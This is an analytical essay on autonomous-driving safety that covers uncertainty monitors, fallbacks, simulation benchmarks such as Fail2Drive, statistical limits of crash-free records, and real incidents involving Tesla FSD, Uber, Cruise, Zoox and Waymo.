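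The hazards should include both perturbations and unfamiliar scenes. Engineers have to keep them out of training, calibration, the choice of threshold and the choice between finished versions. They should withhold whole kinds of perturbation, since robustness to one kind rarely carries over to others. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a simulation study of monitors and fallbacks, took one of these precautions by setting aside 40 routes for tuning an uncertainty monitor and excluding them from the comparison for every method. A withheld scene can be used for only one test, because it becomes development data once engineers fix a failure it exposed.

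For each run, testers count crashes and needless stops and measure the distance completed. They can define a needless stop objectively because the simulator holds the true position of every object. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts hard braking as unnecessary if the true scene did not require it, and counts required braking as missed if the car never braked during the episode. The four versions should also drive ordinary routes, where almost every emergency stop is needless.

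### Fewer crashes by driving less

A monitor that cannot detect danger can still reduce crashes by ending drives before the car reaches a hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 one-kilometre routes each have a hazard at the 800-metre mark, and that the car crashes at one hazard in ten. Testers then add a monitor that uses no sensor data and ends half of the drives at random, after 400 metres on average.

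| Measure | No monitor | Random stops |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 100 | 50 |
| Distance driven | 980 km | 690 km |
| Crashes per 100 km | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Hazards reached | 1,000 | 500 |
| Crashes per hazard reached | 10% | 10% |

Crashes fall by half and crashes per kilometre by 29 per cent, although the car handles hazards exactly as badly as before.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) compares models by the share of routes still free of collisions after a given distance, because comparing by time would reward slow driving. Comparing by distance can still favour a car that makes less progress. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), a planner without its reward for progress moved forward much less and also had fewer collisions per kilometre. Testers should therefore report crashes per hazard reached. They can also add a fifth version of the car that stops as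 often as the real monitor would, but at random moments. If the real monitor prevents no more crashes than this version, its benefit comes from making the car drive less.

### One change to a familiar route

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much driving models' performance drops when one feature of a familiar scene changes. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The road, start and destination are the same within each pair, but the second route has an unfamiliar feature, such as an animal where a pedestrian would normally cross. This pairing makes it easier to attribute a failure to the change. CARNOVEL, from Filos and colleagues, had already tested whether planners detect and recover from unfamiliar scenes.

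The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The table shows where the four strongest models lost most, using a score that combines the driving score and the success rate.

| What changes | Example | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The required behaviour | Vehicles block every lane, so the car must wait | 53.6% |
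| The look of something to steer around | Unfamiliar obstacles, or roadworks without the warning sign | 33.6% |
| The look of something to brake for | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Something irrelevant | Roadworks in the next lane | Small |

Poor sensor data can't explain all of these failures. One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so it has no cameras or lidar to perturb. Its success rate still fell from 85.0 to 58.0 per cent, and it did especially badly on completely blocked roads. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models, including one with lidar, went from almost perfect scores to zero.

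Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models keep following the lane when a scene is strange because they never learned to stop or wait as a fallback. The researchers also extended a rule-based driver, which has access to the simulator's true state, to handle the new scenes. It succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are solvable. Noise training does not address the models' weakness, but a monitor with a fallback might if it recognises the scene as strange.

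### When the score favours forcing a way through

CARLA's driving score increases with route completion, so when the right decision is to stop, a car that keeps going can score higher than one that stops. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby showed this in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (November 2026) with two parked cars on either side of a lane. They narrowed the gap in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing, and classed the four narrowest settings as blocked. Each agent drove each setting three times.

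| Agent | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score when blocked | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs and had the highest score. Forcing a way through did not always lead to a high score, since BridgeDrive also never stopped and had the lowest average. But in one pair of runs at the fully closed gap, with the same traffic seed, BridgeDrive pushed through and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1.

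The last column is the researchers' alternative measure, averaged over this test and two in which the car turns left across oncoming traffic:

$$\mathrm{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big)$$

The measure gives blocked and passable cases equal weight, so a car that never moves scores 0.5, higher than four of the six agents in the table. On real roads most gaps are passable, so testers still have to count needless stops separately.

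Bulat and colleagues also plot two curves against the width of the gap. Commitment is the probability that the agent tries to pass, and competence is the probability that it passes without contact. TFv6's curves reach one half at almost the same width (2.82 and 2.84 metres), so it tends to try roughly when it is likely to succeed. SimLingo tries at every width, but is more likely than not to pass without contact only when the gap is at least about 3.38 metres wide. These curves would be a good test of a monitor and fallback, which should move the commitment curve towards the competence curve but not past it.

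A driving system that stops for an obstacle may still fail to wait for traffic. When the gaps between oncoming cars were too short for a left turn, TFv6 waited in only 6 of 29 cases and the expert in 13.

### Monitors tested with their fallbacks

*AutoAgent0* provides the most direct evidence on whether a monitor and fallback work together. On 160 Fail2Drive routes, the planner SparseDriveV2 succeeded 63.8 per cent of the time by itself and 46.3 per cent with an uncertainty monitor that could slow or stop the car. On the altered routes alone, success fell from 52.5 to 32.5 per cent. The average driving score hardly changed, rising from 66.7 to 67.6.

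The monitor raised an alarm when the planner's scores for its candidate paths were too similar in three successive updates. In one run with a pedestrian in the lane, the scores were too similar for fewer than three updates, so the monitor raised no alarm, and the car hit the pedestrian. The test was also somewhat unfavourable to the monitor because its braking plan could replace the original only if it scored higher on a measure that rewards progress. A correct alarm might therefore have had no effect.

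A second approach checks each planned path against a separate list of detected objects and brakes if no path passes. The table shows the results as the researchers added more parts. Success requires finishing without a collision, a serious traffic violation or a timeout.

| System | Collisions per route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Path check, with braking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
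| Path check with refined object detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| The same, with recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The path check prevented 79 per cent of collisions, but the car often had no way to continue. Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or driving around the obstacle, raised the success rate but almost tripled the collisions compared with braking alone. Whether to add these manoeuvres depends on how much worse a collision is than a stranded car, and a single score does not show this trade-off.

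Choosing the threshold involves a similar trade-off. In a smaller test of 34 routes, the default setting led to two collisions and two timeouts, while the strictest led to no collisions and 12 timeouts. These results also depend on the simulation's assumption of 20 planning updates a second. On the test computers, the planner averaged about 0.6 seconds per update, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 8 metres.

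### Whether robustness to synthetic noise carries over

Early evidence from image recognition was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on synthetic perturbations and on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object. More accurate models tend to do better on both, so the researchers measured what they called effective robustness:

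$$\rho = a_{\text{changed}} - \beta(a_{\text{standard}})$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would have on the changed images. The correlation between effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and to one set of new photographs was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

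This result is compatible with the much higher correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found between synthetic perturbations and real bad weather. They compared raw scores, so part of their correlation may arise because better models do better everywhere. Synthetic snow and blur also resemble bad weather more than they resemble a new collection of photographs.

Neither study shows whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* tested this and found no benefit. The researchers trained object detectors on about 270,000 street images, either clear or with synthetic fog, and tested them on 1,140 photographs taken in real fog. On a precision scale from 0 to 100, the detector trained on clear images scored 6.5, and the two trained on synthetic fog scored 6.3 and 5.9. All three scores are very low, partly because the real photographs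 came from a different region, and scores this low could hide a small benefit.

In the same study, people preferred the new synthetic fog to an older version in 93 per cent of comparisons, but its realistic appearance gave detectors no measurable advantage either.

Synthetic weather seems more useful when combined with real recordings. A detector trained only on real fog scored 25.5. Training on synthetic fog first lowered the score to about 24.7 with standard settings, and raised it by at most 1.2 points with a higher learning rate. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), lidar detectors trained on both real and synthetic snow did better in snow than those trained on real snow and clear weather. *WILD SAM* (2026) also reports better detection in real bad weather after training on simulated and real data together.

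### Whether noise training silences the monitor

Noise training rewards a model for correct answers on degraded images, and usually for being confident in them. A monitor that relies on the model's confidence may then raise no alarm in fog. A monitor that measures distance from the training data can have the same problem, because that data now includes foggy images. Raising no alarm is correct if the car can now drive safely in that fog, but dangerous if slightly thicker fog hides a lorry.

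The closest large study concerns image recognition. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 methods of detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of one network, trained in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of ordinary training, then declined very slightly on average (a correlation of −0.08) as more advanced training raised accuracy further. The combination of training and detection method mattered more, explaining 21 per cent of the variation in results. A monitor that works well with one version of a model may therefore work badly after retraining.

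Methods based on distances or statistics of the network's internal features were the most stable. However, one of them, GRAM, was good at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones but no better than chance at finding mistakes on familiar images, and a car needs to do both.

Noise training does not have to make a model overconfident. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of recognition in snow and rain, argues that augmentation learned from real variation can improve both accuracy and calibration. But neither study tests a driving system with a monitor attached. Fu and colleagues measured noise training for driving without a monitor, and *AutoAgent0* compared monitors without varying the noise training. It is plausible that noise training silences a driving system's monitor, but none of these studies measured that effect.

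The four-version experiment can measure it, but the result can have more than one explanation. In the invented example, the monitor and fallback prevented 60 per cent of crashes without noise training and 40 per cent with it. Noise training may have weakened the monitor, or it may have left the monitor unchanged and removed the failures that were easiest to detect. To find out which, testers can take the hazards where both models crash without a monitor, set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate, and compare how often each raises an alarm. If the noise-trained model's monitor raises fewer alarms on these shared failures, the training has weakened it.

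### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system gets through $n$ independent hazards without a crash. If its true crash probability is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without a crash, the probability of a crash could still be as high as about 3 per cent per run. For the 34 routes without a collision in *AutoAgent0*, it could be as high as about 8 per cent per route.

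The runs have to be independent. Repeating a scene 100 times gives good evidence about that scene but very little about others. Some repetition is still necessary because CARLA is not fully repeatable. When Bulat and colleagues ran the same scene five times with the same seed, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Fail2Drive has 17 kinds of altered scene, and even a system that handled them all could fail on up to 16 per cent of new kinds. That bound assumes the designers drew the 17 at random from everything that happens on real roads.

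For deaths, the numbers become very large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least as safe as a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A system exactly as safe as the benchmark would pass this test only 5 per cent of the time, since it would average three deaths over that distance. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to be about 4.3 times as safe. If one death occurred, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles. A major software change also weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles belong to a different system.

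### Scenarios nobody has listed

The safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working camera that misses an overturned lorry. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can test the system directly on known hazardous scenarios and improve it, but they cannot write tests for hazardous scenarios they have not thought of.

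Under the standard, engineers search for unknown scenarios and limit the risk that remains. They can vary simulated scenes at random, drive long distances on varied roads and study unexpected events. Once they discover a scenario, they can deal with it. The manufacturer has to argue before release that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep watching for new hazards afterwards. Tests withheld from the people who built the system imitate unknown scenarios, but they contain only what the testers could imagine.

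Engineers can use the surprises they have recorded to estimate the probability that the next one will be of a new kind. If $n_1$ of $n$ recorded surprises are each of a kind seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of this probability is $n_1/n$. For example, if 40 of 500 surprises are one-offs, the estimate is 8 per cent. The estimate holds only while the car keeps driving in similar conditions, so a new city or a first winter can make it far too low. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the next new surprise will be.

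## What the record on public roads shows

Self-driving vehicles on public roads encounter situations that no tester anticipated. In a few cases, official or company documents give enough detail to work out whether the sensing, the uncertainty estimate, the alarm or the fallback failed first.

### Tesla's late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a level 2 system, so the driver is always the fallback. It uses only cameras to sense the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

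After 17 months of investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported in March that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this monitor either missed common conditions such as sun glare and airborne obscurants or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

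The sensing and the alarm therefore failed together, and the driver had almost no time to compensate. This is the simplest form of the shared-fault problem. FSD has no second kind of sensor to compare with the cameras, so the monitor has to detect spoiled images using only the images themselves.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is a weak claim, because an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla did not make it about the other six. NHTSA says its concern covers both the original and updated monitor, and it is examining six more recent incidents. In March it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

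The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. It was still open in early December 2026.

### The intervals the regulator wants measured

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks for the same quantities that are used in the handover time budget.

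| Interval requested | What it would show |
|---|---|
| From when the glare, fog or dust comes into view until the system recognises it | How slow the monitor is |
| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | How long it hesitates |
| From first detection until an alert to the driver | How much warning time the software uses up |
| From the alert until the system disengages | How long the driver has to take over |
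| From the last visibility alert until the crash | How long the drivers in real crashes had |

If a monitor takes two seconds to recognise dust and another second to issue an alert, a car at 65 miles per hour travels 87 metres before the driver is warned. If the alert comes one second before impact, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking will not do so before the collision.

NHTSA also asks for the farthest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility range where Tesla knows it. Anyone could use those figures to work out the highest speed at which an FSD car can stop within the range it sees. For two versions of the monitor, the agency asks for the alarm threshold, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It also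 asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and needless slowing, and whether the monitor missed more real cases afterwards. Any monitor of this kind is likely to face pressure to cut false alarms, because dangers are so rare.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that sound speeds up takeovers, so the silent yellow message seems worse than the alert it replaced. Tesla may have had evidence for the change, and NHTSA has asked for that evidence.

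Tesla says publicly that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025 it told investors that a new "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Even if that is right, the method would help much less in thick dust or fog, where too little light from the car ahead reaches the lens. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras. Such contradictions are a real difficulty, but a monitor can also use them as a reason to slow down. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

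The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more ability than the system has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". The fallback depends on drivers watching the road, and drivers who believe such statements have less reason to do so when the sun is low.

### Changing classifications in Tempe

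In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors worked, and a timeline published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in 2019 shows that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

The software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. Without that history, it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The designers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

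By the speed formula from earlier, with a half-second delay and moderate braking at 4 m/s², the car needed about 58 metres to stop, so it could have started braking as late as three seconds before the impact and still stopped in time. For more than two seconds before that point, the system kept changing its classification of an object near the car's path, and the car did not slow down. The repeated changes were a usable sign of uncertainty, but no part of the system used them to make the car drive more cautiously.

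When the software recognised a hazard, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited for a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay is the persistence rule from the discussion of alarms, and the car covered about 20 metres during it. Under ideal conditions, immediate full braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from the actual 39 miles per hour to about 17.

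The last fallback was the safety operator, who had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so the car had no independent backup controller. The Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its class changed. In a replay of the crash data, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, though the engineers already knew this scene.

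### Too confident and too cautious

A crash involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a clear example of a bad uncertainty estimate. In April 2025, one of its empty cars was travelling at more than 40 miles per hour in Las Vegas when another car approached its lane from a driveway and then stopped. The cars collided, causing minor damage but no injuries. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and attributed the crash risk to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other car would do.

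Predictions about other drivers will sometimes be wrong. They cause harm when the range around the prediction is so narrow that the planner does not prepare for anything else. If the software had given a 30 per cent probability that the other car would stop at the edge of the lane, a cautious planner would have slowed earlier. Perturbing the camera images probably would not reveal this fault, because the car could detect the other vehicle.

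An earlier Zoox recall involved the opposite error, excessive braking. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), NHTSA had opened an investigation after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. Zoox acknowledged that its software might react too cautiously to a newly green light and brake harder than necessary when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In tests on empty simulated tracks, such braking would count as a harmless false alarm.

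### A fallback that did the harm

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. Exponent found that the car had misjudged where the pedestrian was and had classified the collision as a side impact. Because of this confident but mistaken assessment, the car carried out its fallback of moving out of traffic. That is sensible after an ordinary side impact, but it was about the worst response available with a person under the car.

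Engineers usually assume that uncertainty ends once a car reaches its minimal risk condition. The Cruise collision makes it hard to defend a pull-over manoeuvre that doesn't first check whether the car can move safely. A car that has hit something and can't account for it should stay where it is, even if that blocks a lane. Cruise made roughly this change when it recalled 950 vehicles.

In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of meeting the fault at least once in that distance is about 5 to 39 per cent, so a company could easily drive that far without finding it. Testers could have looked for it by giving the collision software false information about the direction of an impact, then checking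 what the car did next.

According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits for deployment and for driverless testing.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

A power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to the company's statement in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo admits in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

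According to the published accounts, the cars sensed the dark signals correctly, and it was reasonable for any one of them to ask for help. The fallback failed because a single cause can prompt hundreds of such requests at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. I think that distinction is not as sharp as it sounds, since the rule for when to ask for confirmation is also software.

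Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might have meant freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) reports that Waymo responded by giving its cars information about large outages, so that they act more "decisively" and can pull over without overloading the remote workers. In effect, this raises the threshold for asking a remote worker for help. It should shorten the queue, but it also makes a person less likely to check a car that is wrong about a junction.

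### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported.

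Here the sensing worked and the alarm changed the car's behaviour, but the response was too weak. Slowing down helps when a lorry is half hidden in fog, because it shortens the stopping distance, but it does nothing about the depth of the water or the strength of the current. The car can't distinguish these problems using an alarm that gives only the level of danger and not the kind.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy while it worked on the software, it narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This protection depends on knowing about the flood in advance. On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told AJC (2026) that the flooding had started before the flash flood advisory. One of the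 newspaper's videographers was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The company had already stopped service in San Antonio, and it paused service in Atlanta and three other Texas cities.

Waymo had more warning in San Francisco on 18 November. It tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then one car was blocking a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. This failure was milder than the one in April because nobody was swept away, but the cars still caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. If a fleet is limited too late, each car still on the road has to handle the water by itself.

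### Smoke and roadworks

Heavy smoke is both a sensor problem and an unfamiliar scene, because it hides the road and usually means there is a fire with people working around it. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by smoke and not marked off with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed out, and firefighters then put down cones.

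The first failure was in detection. According to Zoox's recall report, the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The later steps worked, since the car stopped and the remote worker got it out without injuries. But the car had already entered the scene, where a stopped car can obstruct a fire engine. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the head of NHTSA had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers.

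Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles with the affected software. According to NHTSA's earlier version of the report, the company first strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from fires. It released new software on 15 July. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. This is only mildly reassuring, because the recalled software had been on the road for about two months when the event happened, and a fleet of that size may not encounter many burning buildings in that time.

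Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows that one repair may not cover a whole class of unexpected situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, the company states that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The remedy slows a car that may be in a work zone and adds remote assistance. But three Waymo cars later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and California barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state cited repeated incursions despite corrective actions. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

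### What operators do about weather and dirt

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) is the most detailed recent description of how an operator handles weather. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, and use automated cleaning and heating elements to keep the sensors clear. This prevents noise that the software would otherwise have to be trained to handle.

The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface. When it detects low traction, the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also measures the weather and shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city, so when one car slides on ice, the others can drive more cautiously. Waymo tests these functions on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and sets rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions.

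The set of layers is sensible and closely matches the methods in the research literature. But Waymo's account gives no detection ranges in fog, alarm rates or failure rates for the cleaning system. It mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow. Even if Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in about 17,000 miles.

### What goes unrecorded

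Successful fallbacks rarely appear in public records. Suppose FSD cars encountered dangerous glare 900 times, and the monitor warned the driver in time in 891 cases but the other nine ended in crashes. An investigator who looked only at the crashes would find that the monitor had failed in all nine, although it had worked 99 per cent of the time. The same nine crashes could also come from a monitor that almost never worked, if attentive drivers had prevented the other crashes without its help. NHTSA's findings show that the monitor has a serious weakness, but not how often it fails.

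Data on exposure, the miles driven in the relevant conditions, are often missing as well. Nine crashes would be about one per 1.1 million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in glare and fog, but one per 111 million if they had driven a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility, so even a full answer may not show which rate is closer to the truth.

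Public figures for robotaxis are better but can't be combined. The California State Assembly reports 61.5 million miles for Waymo in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and 927 crashes reported to NHTSA by all self-driving companies over 12 months. These totals cover different companies and periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful crash rate. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million miles by cars with testing permits and counts how often a safety driver took over, a measure that doesn't apply to driverless cars.

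Some crashes are missing from the record, and others lack important details. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Without the video, the failure of the car's fallback might have been recorded as an ordinary collision.

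Even an accurate crash rate would not show how much noise training, uncertainty estimation or fallbacks had contributed to it. Waymo publishes comparisons between its crash rates and those of human drivers, but these measure the whole service, including its maps, its choice of roads and its decisions not to drive in storms. To separate the effects of the methods, a company would have to publish something like the four-version comparison. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar information, the expected and actual reduction in crash rate from each change to the monitor. Tesla may ask the agency to keep the answers confidential.
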